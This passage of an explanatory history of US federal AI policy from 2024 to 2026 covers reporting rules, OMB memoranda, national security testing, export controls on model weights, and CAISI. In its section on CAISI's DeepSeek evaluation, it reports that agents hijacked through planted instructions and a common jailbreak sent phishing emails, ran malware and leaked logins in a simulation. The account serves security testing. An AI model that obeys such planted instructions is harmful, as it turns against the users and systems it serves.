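While AISI relied on invitations, BIS could use the DPA to compel companies to answer questions. On 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, it sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. In September it proposed turning this single survey into permanent quarterly reporting. BIS's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) called the January survey a pilot.

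The proposal in the Federal Register covered American citizens and permanent residents, anyone located in the United States, and any organisation formed under American law, including its foreign branches. They would have to notify BIS if they did either of the following, or planned to within six months:

- carry out a training run of more than 10^26 operations;
- acquire, develop or come into possession of a computing cluster above the reporting threshold.

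Under the first test, a company would have had to notify BIS of "any AI model training run" of that size, whether or not it considered the model dangerous. BIS defined training to include fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model after the main run. It planned a separate survey for models trained mainly on biological data.

BIS's proposal kept the order's capacity threshold for clusters at 10^20 operations per second but raised the threshold for network speed from over 100 to over 300 gigabits per second, which would have excluded clusters with slower connections. But it also dropped the order's condition that the machines sit in a single data centre, so an owner of several closely linked buildings might have had to report them as one cluster.

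The proposal also partly clarified how to count operations. Some AI chips can skip calculations that involve zeros, a shortcut known as sparsity, and their makers often advertise the higher speed this allows. BIS told owners to use the speed without sparsity and to count multiplying two numbers and adding a third as two operations. It still did not say how precise the numbers had to be.

Notifications would have been due on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October. An April notification would have covered everything planned up to 15 October. BIS would then have sent questions on the matters listed in the order. The company would have had 30 days to answer them, 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven days to respond to any request for clarification. After its last reportable activity, a company would have had to confirm for seven more quarters that it had nothing new to report.

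BIS estimated that at most 15 large technology companies, and possibly none, were above the thresholds. It put the total burden at 5,000 hours a year, which for 15 companies is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months' work for one employee. Security may have been a bigger worry than paperwork, since the reports would have collected details of how each company protected its most valuable models. The DPA required BIS to keep the reports confidential, and BIS asked for advice on how to collect and store them.

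The comment period closed on 11 October 2024. The entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) in AGORA, an online collection of AI policies, listed the rule as not yet final in a copy collected that November. BIS never finished the rule, so the new administration could abandon the proposal without a new rulemaking.

### Rules for the government's own use of AI

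OMB had more control over its task because its instructions applied to agencies, not AI developers. In March 2024 it issued memorandum M-24-10, which required each agency to appoint a chief AI officer and publish a yearly inventory of its uses of AI. The largest agencies also had to set up governance boards of senior officials. The memorandum did not cover national security systems.

M-24-10 set its strictest requirements for two categories of high-risk AI use. "Safety-impacting" uses could significantly affect, for example, human life or critical infrastructure, and "rights-impacting" uses included decisions about a person's benefits, job or liberty. By 1 December 2024, agencies had to assess the likely effects of each such use, test the system in realistic conditions, have it independently reviewed, monitor it and train its operators. For rights-impacting uses, they also had to look for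 discrimination and generally give people a way to challenge a decision. An agency that could not meet these requirements had to stop using the system unless it obtained an extension or its chief AI officer granted a waiver.

Because this test was based on how a system was used, it covered very different systems from those covered by the order's computing thresholds. A simple program that helped decide disability claims could face the full set of requirements, while a frontier model that staff used to summarise meetings might face almost none.

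M-24-18, which OMB issued in September 2024, extended this approach to purchasing. It told agencies to get the information they would need from suppliers to comply with M-24-10, to protect government data, and to avoid contracts that made it hard to switch suppliers. Most of it applied to contracts from solicitations issued on or after 23 March 2025, by which time Biden had left office.

### The October 2024 memorandum and the TRAINS Taskforce

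M-24-10 left out national security systems because the order had called for a separate memorandum on them. Biden signed that memorandum, NSM-25, on 24 October 2024, with a classified annex. It covered the government's own use of AI, as well as who should test private companies' models and for which dangers.

The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) made AISI the government's main point of contact with AI developers. AISI would lead voluntary, unclassified testing of whether models posed cyber, biological or chemical risks or could act autonomously. If any agency found that a model could seriously harm public safety, AISI would pass the finding and any recommendations to the developer. Agencies that tested AI systems had to share their results with AISI within 30 days, subject to rules on classified information.

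NSM-25 gave the classified work to agencies with the relevant secrets and expertise:

| Agency | Testing duty | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Seek to test at least two frontier models before release | 180 days |
| NSA, through its AI Security Center | Develop rapid classified testing of whether models could aid cyber attacks | 120 days |
| Energy Department, mainly through the National Nuclear Security Administration | Seek to develop rapid testing for nuclear and radiological risks | 120 days |
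| Energy Department | Complete initial nuclear and radiological tests of a frontier model | 180 days, and within 30 days of receiving the model |

The Energy Department led testing for nuclear risks, even when the tests were unclassified. Testers may need secret weapons information, which the department holds, to judge whether a model's answer would help someone build a nuclear weapon. The department was to test models as supplied and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning that might bring out more dangerous abilities. It also had to build secure facilities for running openly available and private models. For chemical and biological weapons, NSM-25 required only a pilot project and a plan for future classified tests.

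These were firm instructions to agencies, but they created no duty for companies. AISI's task was "subject to private sector cooperation", and the NSA and the Energy Department could test a company's unreleased model only if the company agreed. Each military or intelligence agency, not AISI, had to decide whether a system it wanted to use was suitable.

The timing was another weakness. The 120-day deadlines fell on 21 February 2025, a month after the change of president, and Alston & Bird's *President Biden Signs First National Security Memorandum Focused on AI*, a law firm's summary, put the 180-day deadline at 22 April. The test of o1 was a start on AISI's target of two models, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet had come out two days before Biden signed the memorandum.

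In November 2024, AISI set up and chaired the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce to coordinate the work. The taskforce brought together the Defense Department, including the NSA; the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security, including CISA; and the National Institutes of Health. Members were to work together to develop new tests, assess risks and carry out red-teaming, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

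Several of the same agencies contributed to the o1 test the following month. Experts from the NSA and CISA reviewed records of the models' attempts at the cyber challenges and commented on how realistic the challenges were. Specialists from the National Institutes of Health and Homeland Security helped with the biology tests. The taskforce continued after the administration ended and AISI was renamed, and by May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies.

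### Export controls on model weights

In its last week, the administration used a much stronger power, export controls. BIS announced the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion on 13 January 2025, and it took effect the same day (Federal Register, 2025). Because export controls are exempt from notice and comment, BIS could issue the framework as an interim final rule, which takes effect while the agency is still collecting comments.

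Most of the diffusion rule dealt with exports of advanced AI chips, but it also created the first controls aimed at the weights of frontier models. The new category, 4E091, covered closed models (those with unpublished weights) trained with more than 10^26 operations. The law firm Perkins Coie's analysis, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, explains that BIS treated computing power as a reasonable proxy for a model's performance. Sending the weights of these models to any other country required a licence unless an exception applied.

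BIS would, by default, refuse a licence unless the destination was one of 18 listed partners, including Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan (*BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*). Companies based in the United States or the listed places often would not need to apply, because an exception let them receive weights in those places, and in most other countries if they stored the weights in a sufficiently secure data centre. The exception did not cover Macau or a group of restricted countries that includes China.

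AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) sets out those security conditions, which were demanding. Companies had to store the weights on machines that held no other organisation's data, vet staff with unescorted access, and have an outside assessor check every year that the data centre met federal security standards. They also had to limit how fast data could leave through any interface that gave access to the weights. If the permitted rate would let someone extract the weights within six months, the company could offer access only through a narrow, carefully reviewed interface, such as one for running the model.

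For example, a model with 500 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up one terabyte. Six months is about 15.8 million seconds, so the stricter condition would apply to any interface that could send out more than roughly 63 kilobytes per second.

BIS also tried to stop companies from avoiding the control by training models abroad. The rule covered weights produced in foreign facilities that used controlled American chips. BIS warned American cloud companies that helping a customer based outside the United States and the listed places to train such a model created a substantial risk of an illegal export. The rule still allowed ordinary use of a model over the internet, because the user does not receive the weights.

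The control exempted published weights, so a developer that needed a licence to send a model's weights privately to a company in Brazil could instead publish them for anyone to download. The control was therefore aimed at theft and private transfers, and it gave the government no authority over a developer's decision to make a powerful model public.

The order had used a threshold of 10^26 training operations to decide who filed reports. Using the same threshold to decide who needed an export licence made mistakes more serious, since the developer of a harmless model above it could now lose foreign customers. Few companies would have been affected at first. BIS had said four months earlier that the threshold exceeded the computing power used to train "all or virtually all models in use".

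BIS (2025) gave exporters 120 days from publication, until 15 May 2025, to comply with most of the rule, and a year to meet the main security conditions for data centres. That left the Trump administration to decide whether to enforce it. BIS later announced it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

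## Revocation and review, January to June 2025

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. Three days later he signed a second order telling officials to review everything agencies had done under the revoked order. The reporting duty for developers ended immediately. Most of the rest of Biden's framework lasted longer, and the diffusion rule formally remained in the regulations until November 2026.

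### The two orders

Executive Order 14148 revoked 78 orders and memoranda from Biden's term. The order on AI is 59th on the list, between orders on COVID-19 vaccination for federal workers and sanctions over the West Bank. In the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), Trump justified all the revocations together, accusing the previous administration of "deeply unpopular, inflationary, illegal, and radical practices". He cited diversity programmes, border policy and climate policy as examples, but gave no reason specific to AI.

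The order also required two reviews. The directors of two White House bodies, the Domestic Policy Council and the National Economic Council, had to review what the government had done under the revoked orders and rescind, replace or amend it as appropriate. The National Security Advisor had to review every national security memorandum from Biden's term and recommend, within 45 days, which ones Trump should rescind.

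Trump reported the revocation to Congress on 17 March, in a letter printed as *House Document 119-28* (White House, 2025). He cited the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the legal basis for the 2023 order's provisions on foreign customers of cloud companies.

In Executive Order 14179, issued on 23 January, Trump gave reasons specific to AI. He credited American leadership in the field to free markets, research institutions and entrepreneurial spirit. He called the policies he was removing "barriers to American AI innovation", but did not identify which provisions of the 2023 order had held companies back. He also wanted AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The order, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), made it policy to sustain and enhance "America's global AI dominance"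 to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security.

The order set three tasks:

- The president's science and technology assistant, his special adviser for AI and crypto, and the National Security Advisor had to start at once on finding any action under Executive Order 14110 that conflicted with the new policy or obstructed it. Agencies would then suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose to, as far as the law allowed. Where that took time, they had to grant every exemption available in the meantime.
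- OMB had 60 days, until 24 March, to revise its two memoranda on the government's own use of AI.
- The same three officials had 180 days, until 22 July, to send Trump an AI action plan.

An agency could therefore keep a measure from Biden's time if it did not get in the way of the new policy.

In the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an order he signed that December, Trump wrote that he had revoked "my predecessor's attempt to paralyze this industry" under Executive Order 14179. But the order of 20 January had already revoked Biden's order.

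### What ended and what lasted

| Measure | Outcome | How it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' duty to report training runs, clusters and test results | Ended | Trump revoked the order behind it on 20 January 2025 |
| BIS's proposed rule on quarterly reports | Ended | BIS never issued a final version |
| The 2023 White House commitments | Left standing | Neither order mentioned them |
| The 2024 testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | Left standing | The government renegotiated them in 2026 |
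| OMB memoranda M-24-10 and M-24-18 | Rewritten | OMB replaced them in April 2025 |
| The October 2024 national security memorandum, NSM-25 | Left standing | Trump replaced it only in June 2026 |
| The diffusion rule | Left standing but unenforced | BIS stopped enforcement in May 2025 and rescinded the rule in November 2026 |
| The AI Safety Institute | Renamed | It became CAISI in June 2025, with a changed list of tasks |

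### The reporting duty

Executive Order 14110 had directed the Commerce Department to make companies report, and the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had conducted one mandatory survey and proposed a rule. Revocation removed that directive but left part of the proposal's legal basis in place. The law firm Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* describes the proposal as resting principally on the 2023 order and the Defense Production Act, which was still in force. BIS could probably have sent more surveys, and perhaps finished the rule, under the statute alone. But the new president had just told agencies to remove obstacles to AI, and BIS did neither.

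The Commerce Department had argued for the reports only four months earlier. It expected them to take the whole industry a few thousand hours a year, which is hard to describe as a barrier to innovation. Critics in Congress had a better objection, that the Defense Production Act was the wrong law for requiring the reports, but Trump did not use it, and neither of his orders mentioned the reports.

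The government lost a planned system of quarterly reporting that had never begun. If BIS had finished the rule, it would have learned of very large training runs up to six months ahead. Without the rule, federal officials had to rely on what developers chose to tell them.

### The agreements with companies

The 2023 commitments were the companies' own promises, not a presidential action that could be revoked. They were to last until regulations replaced them. The revocation made such regulations less likely, so the commitments formally remained in effect with no foreseeable end. But the White House had never monitored them, and the new president showed no interest in starting.

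The testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were separate documents between each company and AISI. Trump's orders did not mention them. The Commerce Department did not mention them either when it renamed the institute, although it gave the renamed centre the job of making voluntary agreements with developers. The government renegotiated both agreements in 2026, which suggests they had stayed in force.

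### OMB's replacement memoranda

OMB had less freedom than BIS to drop its earlier work, because the AI in Government Act of 2020 required it to give agencies guidance. According to the law firm Akin's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI* (2025), OMB issued M-25-21, on how agencies use AI, on 3 April 2025. That was ten days after Trump's deadline. OMB issued M-25-22, on how agencies buy AI, alongside it.

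Both new memoranda differed from the old ones much less than officials implied by presenting them as a break with the past. In the White House announcement (2025), Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, blamed agencies' slow adoption of AI largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes". Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) compared the new memoranda with the old ones and found the continuity more striking than the change.

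| Subject | Biden's memoranda, 2024 | Trump's memoranda, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chief AI officers, governance boards and inventories of AI uses | Required | Kept |
| Uses that need special safeguards | Two categories, "safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" | One category, "high-impact" |
| Testing, impact assessments and monitoring for those uses | Required | Kept |
| Waivers from the safeguards | Allowed | Kept, and agencies must disclose them publicly |
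| Deadline for meeting the safeguards | 1 December 2024 | April 2026 |
| Government data held by suppliers | Agencies must protect it | Suppliers also need explicit consent to train commercial models on non-public data |

A use counts as high-impact if the AI's output is a main basis for a decision with serious effects on someone's rights, opportunities, safety or access to services. Agencies still have to shut down a high-impact system that cannot meet the safeguards. But the new deadline gave agencies that had missed the old deadline about 16 more months.

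OMB also cut some examples from its list of covered uses, including election infrastructure and copying a person's likeness without consent. M-24-10 had reserved certain duties, such as checking for discrimination, for rights-impacting uses. The single category had no separate set of duties for those uses, and Brookings does not list checking for discrimination among the safeguards that carried over.

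M-25-22 applies to solicitations issued from October 2025. It keeps the earlier aims of promoting competition between suppliers and avoiding dependence on any one of them, and adds a push for agencies to "maximize" their use of American AI. The General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing, had 200 days to build an online collection of sample contract terms and other buying tools. The collection matters because, as Brookings pointed out, OMB's terms apply to suppliers only once agencies write them into contracts or purchasing regulations.

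Some of this continuity exists because Trump's own order of December 2020 had required agencies to list their uses of AI. OMB was therefore partly returning to his earlier policy.

### The October 2024 memorandum

NSM-25 seemed more vulnerable because Biden had written in its first section that it carried out section 4.8 of Executive Order 14110 (AGORA, *National Security Memorandum on AI*). It therefore fell under the reviews in both of Trump's orders. The National Security Advisor had until 6 March 2025 to make recommendations on Biden's memoranda.

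Trump revoked the order that called for the memorandum but left the memorandum itself in force for another 15 months. Revoking the order did not cancel it, because a memorandum is a directive in its own right. The NSA and the Energy Department therefore still had to develop tests of frontier models, with deadlines in February and April 2025, while the White House was deciding whether to keep the memorandum.

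Trump rescinded NSM-25 in a new memorandum, NSPM-11, as the law firm Crowell & Moring explains in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*. He signed it on 5 June 2026 and complained in it that Biden's version had "burdened American AI adoption". Two former officials, Nguyen and Horowitz, assessed the change for the Council on Foreign Relations in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*. Horowitz, who had worked on military AI policy at the Pentagon, saw more continuity than change in the policy itself.

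### The diffusion rule

BIS issued the diffusion rule under the Export Control Reform Act, so revoking Executive Order 14110 did not affect the rule's legal force. Companies were due to start complying with most of it on 15 May 2025. On 13 May, BIS announced that it was rescinding the rule and would publish a regulation to formalize the rescission and later issue a replacement.

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. Jeffery Kessler, the head of BIS, called Biden's AI policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and told enforcement staff not to apply the rule. The same day, BIS issued guidance on the risks of using Huawei's AI chips,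 on letting Chinese companies train models with American chips, and on preventing chip diversion.

BIS had only stopped enforcing the rule, but the press, including Nextgov in *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025), reported that it was gone. In the web version of its press release, the department said it had "announced" a rescission, while in the PDF it said it had "initiated" one. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, asked Congress's audit office in November 2025 whether the announcement itself counted as a rule. If it did, the Congressional Review Act required the department to send it to Congress before it could take effect.

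GAO agreed with her on the main point. In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision of 12 May 2026, it found that the order not to enforce the diffusion rule was itself a rule, because it was final, applied to every company, and suspended licensing duties that the diffusion rule would otherwise have imposed. The announced rescission was only a plan, because the department had taken none of the steps needed to carry it out, and the diffusion rule remained legally in effect.

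Commerce had argued that it was only telling the public how it would use its enforcement discretion. Agencies can choose which violations to pursue, but GAO objected to a blanket decision to pursue none because it affected companies in much the same way as repeal.

This meant that a company that sent a covered model's weights abroad without a required licence might have broken a rule that BIS had publicly told its staff to ignore. The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking transactions against the rule, because the government has five years to bring a case over an export violation. The decision changed little else. Congress could in theory have struck down the non-enforcement policy by joint resolution, but Trump could have vetoed the resolution.

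BIS could have avoided the problem by removing the rule in a single step without notice and comment, the same way Biden's officials had introduced it. The delay seems to have come from trouble settling on a replacement. A BIS agenda in September 2025 included one, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025). In March 2026 the Commerce Department withdrew a draft rule that would have required American approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

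Some critics thought that dropping the rule had weakened export controls. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argued that ending enforcement had partly suspended controls on selling advanced chips to Chinese firms (FDD, 2026). On 31 May 2026 the department issued guidance confirming that such sales to Chinese firms' subsidiaries outside China needed a licence.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November, formally ended the diffusion rule 18 months after the announcement. It removed the diffusion rule's worldwide licence requirement and its other changes to the regulations. It replaced them with narrower controls on chips for data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries, and on chip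 exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. These controls concern chips and computing power, whereas the diffusion rule had also included the first American export control aimed at the weights of frontier models, which BIS never enforced.

### From AISI to CAISI

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced on 3 June 2025 that the AI Safety Institute (AISI) would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and said that "these standards" would no longer limit innovators. AISI had no regulatory power, so the complaint fits it poorly.

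Much of AISI's work carried over to CAISI. CAISI would stay within NIST and remain the main point of contact for AI companies. It would still make voluntary agreements with developers, lead unclassified tests for national security risks, write voluntary guidelines, and work with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies. NSM-25, which was still in force, had given AISI a similar role.

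The department narrowed the list of dangers. NSM-25 had asked AISI to test models for cyber, biological and chemical risks and for the ability to act autonomously. CAISI was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The words "such as" left room for tests of autonomy, but it is hard to call a danger demonstrable if nobody has yet seen it in practice. The department also dropped "safety" from the institute's name, and the guidelines would now deal with the security of AI systems.

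Three of the six tasks on CAISI's list concerned other countries. The centre would compare American and adversary systems and track the adoption of foreign AI and the state of international competition. It would examine adversaries' systems for backdoors (hidden ways to control or misuse them) and for foreign influence. It would also represent the United States against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments and help secure American dominance of international AI standards. AISI's best-known foreign work, joint testing with its British counterpart, was not in the statement.

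Observers disagreed about how much the institute had changed. MacKenzie wrote in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, an article for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, that its core mission had continued under a new name. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics*, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and global competitiveness.

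The task list supports both readings, but MacKenzie's better describes the testing of frontier models. CAISI kept the parts of AISI that mattered most for that work, the access agreements and the job of running the tests. Carvao was right about the centre's stated purpose, and a change of purpose could still affect which tests it ran and what it told the public about them.

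## The action plan and the effort to limit state laws, July 2025 to March 2026

Trump's January 2025 order gave his advisers until 22 July to write an AI action plan. They published it on 23 July, the same day Trump signed an order on ideological bias in the AI models that agencies buy. By then, the federal government had dropped its only reporting requirement for frontier developers without replacing it, and states were passing their own AI laws. In December, Trump signed an order meant to stop them.

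### What the Action Plan recommended

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) mostly aims to promote growth through faster permits for data centres, wider use of AI in government and exports of American technology. Its signatories were Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser; David Sacks, his AI adviser; and Marco Rubio, his national security adviser. They wrote that Biden's 2023 order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime", which is a fairer criticism than saying the order itself was such a regime. They did not propose requiring developers to report training runs or submit models for testing.

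The action plan took the dangers of frontier models more seriously than Trump's January order had. It said the most powerful systems might soon pose new national security risks in cyber attacks and in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It also supported testing American models in particular because American companies led the field, and adversaries were likely to have similar capabilities before long.

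More than a dozen of the action plan's recommendations named CAISI. Some repeated tasks the Commerce Department had given it in June, including testing frontier models for national security risks in partnership with their developers and examining adversaries' models for backdoors. The plan also recommended that CAISI study how closely Chinese models followed Communist Party talking points, publish the results "as appropriate", and help developers protect their work from hackers and insiders.

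The action plan treated AI as a tool for cyber defenders as well as attackers. It recommended that Homeland Security set up a centre where operators of critical infrastructure could share warnings about AI threats, and that CISA rewrite its instructions for responding to cyber incidents to cover AI systems.

The action plan's firmest proposal on biological risk was to require every institution with federal research money to use suppliers of genetic material that screen both orders and customers, with real enforcement instead of "voluntary attestation". A model might help someone design a pathogen, but that person would still need the genetic material, which most people would have to order from a supplier. The plan proposed no comparable requirement for AI developers. CAISI would test their models for biological risks only if the developers cooperated.

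The list of dangers left out the risk of a model evading human control, which the 2023 order had included. But the AI Action Plan acknowledged that technologists often cannot explain why a model produces a particular output, and recommended a research programme on interpreting and controlling AI systems.

Each part of the action plan ends in a list of "recommended policy actions", which are not legally binding on agencies. Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, wrote on the day the plan came out that its value would depend on later executive orders and agency action. CAISI can't issue regulations, though Steptoe's *National Security and the AI Action Plan* suggested that its findings might prompt other agencies to regulate.

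### Neutrality in the models the government buys

Executive Order 14319 made one recommendation binding on agencies at once. It requires them to buy only large language models (models that generate text in response to prompts) that meet two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", is that a model should answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", is that a model should not slant its answers towards dogmas "such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). This principle also means that developers should not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

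Trump's order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025) cites an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Founding Fathers. Trump wrote that the government should hesitate to regulate how private companies' models work, so the order relies on the government's power as a customer. A supplier that breaks the terms and fails to fix the problem can lose its contract and have to pay for removing its model.

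OMB had to let suppliers satisfy the neutrality principle by disclosing documents such as the system prompt (the standing instructions that shape a model's answers). A company could therefore sell a model with a political slant if it disclosed the slant.

OMB's instructions were due on 20 November and came out three weeks late. In them OMB's director, Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies to ask every supplier for at least four things:

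- a policy on acceptable uses;
- a summary document, or "card", describing the model, the system or the data;
- guides for users;
- a way for users to report biased or false answers.

For riskier uses, an agency can ask for more, including the results of bias tests, such as a comparison of a model's answers to paired prompts on political topics. It can also ask about filters on the model's output and any changes the developer made to comply with rules from governments other than the federal one, which would include US states. Agencies should avoid demanding model weights. They had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the memorandum expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB decides otherwise. It does not apply to national security systems, though OMB encouraged agencies to follow it there too.

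Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, supported the aim but doubted that the memorandum would achieve it. OMB did not say how detailed the documents had to be, and it let suppliers test their own products. It also told agencies to amend existing contracts only where practicable, or before extending them, although most of the big developers already had contracts. For example, Elon Musk's xAI had signed an 18-month deal in September 2025 to supply its Grok model for 42 cents an agency, and that deal could run until March 2027 on its old terms.

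Grok was also Hickok's example of weak enforcement. A group of civil society organisations, including Hickok's own, had told OMB that Grok broke the neutrality order, citing its claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa and its repetition of Holocaust denial talking points. Kratsios told a Senate subcommittee that the penalties for selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh", but Hickok found no sign that agencies had imposed any, and the government was expanding its use of Grok. Hickok's objection that complaints would mostly reach only the supplier goes too far, because OMB also told agencies to create a way for their own staff to report bad answers. The point about existing contracts seems harder to answer.

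### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI published its first large comparison on 30 September 2025. It tested three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek against four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some that CAISI had built with universities and other agencies. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model beat DeepSeek's best, V3.1, on almost every benchmark.

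The largest differences were in security. CAISI tried to hijack agents by planting malicious instructions in what they read. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as those running on American frontier models. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details in a simulation. With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

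In December CAISI also evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* gives scores for both Chinese developers' models and three of the American ones. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved on six of the eight tests, though much stronger models have come out since.

| Test | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
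|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (cyber) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 50.5 |
| Cybench (cyber) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software engineering) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 56.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 89.3 |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 83.8 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 84.3 |

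Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the first report showed DeepSeek "trailing far behind". That was true on cyber tasks, but DeepSeek's V3.1 was within about a point of the best American score on general knowledge, and it beat Opus 4 in science and mathematics. The result also depends on which American model is compared. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so anyone can download and run its models. The closest American equivalent in the comparison was gpt-oss, which V3.1 beat on six of the eight tests.

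Hartford's *The Demonization of DeepSeek* called the report "a political hit piece disguised as science" and said it contained no evidence of backdoors, spyware or stolen data. Hartford's objection to the framing had some merit, since Lutnick used the results to call reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". But the main security findings were about how easily outsiders could manipulate the models, which is a problem for anyone building on them even if DeepSeek hid nothing in them.

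The censorship results depended heavily on language. Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26 per cent of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when CAISI asked in Chinese, but with 7 per cent in English. An American company using the model in English would see much less of the problem than the headline finding implied.

CAISI's method had improved by the time it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* put the model about eight months behind the American frontier. To get a single measure of ability, CAISI borrowed a technique from school testing called item response theory, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. It estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task, and assumes that the chance of success is:

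p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI then converted abilities to a scale on which every 200 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by about three. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The gap of 460 points means that GPT-5.5's odds were higher by a factor of roughly:

3^(460 ÷ 200) ≈ 12.5

On a task that V4 had an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would therefore succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

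In DeepSeek's own tests, V4 had matched American models that were only two months old. There are good reasons to prefer CAISI's estimate, because CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results and DeepSeek could not have trained on the private ones. But the estimate is a single number, and the gap varied widely by subject. V4 was within three percentage points of GPT-5.5 on three mathematics tests, but solved only 32 per cent of the cyber challenges, compared with 71 per cent for GPT-5.5. Outsiders also can't check results on a private test, and CAISI had yet to publish a full description of the one it built for software engineering.

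CAISI's finding on cost had also changed. In 2025 it reported that one American model cost 35 per cent less than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance, but in 2026 it found that DeepSeek's V4 was cheaper than the nearest American equivalent on five of seven tests.

NIST's account of the V4 tests included no censorship results. That August, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, complained to Lutnick that CAISI had stopped publishing such results. He also cited reports that CAISI had been blocked from releasing model assessments (Khanna, 2026).

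### The December 2025 order, step by step

The Action Plan was fairly cautious about state laws. It proposed keeping federal AI money away from states with burdensome rules, but said that Washington should not interfere with states' rights to pass "prudent laws". On 1 July 2025, shortly before the plan came out, the Senate had rejected a stronger measure, voting 99–1 to strike a long moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

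States kept legislating. In September, California passed SB 53, which requires the largest developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. The law in effect revived part of Biden's reporting scheme, with the same threshold.

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December. Its stated policy is a "minimally burdensome" national framework for AI, and the text in the Federal Register gives officials these tasks:

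| Task | Who | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court | Attorney General | 10 January 2026 |
| Publish a review identifying "onerous" state laws | Commerce Secretary | 11 March 2026 |
| Set conditions on leftover broadband money | Commerce Secretary | 11 March 2026 |
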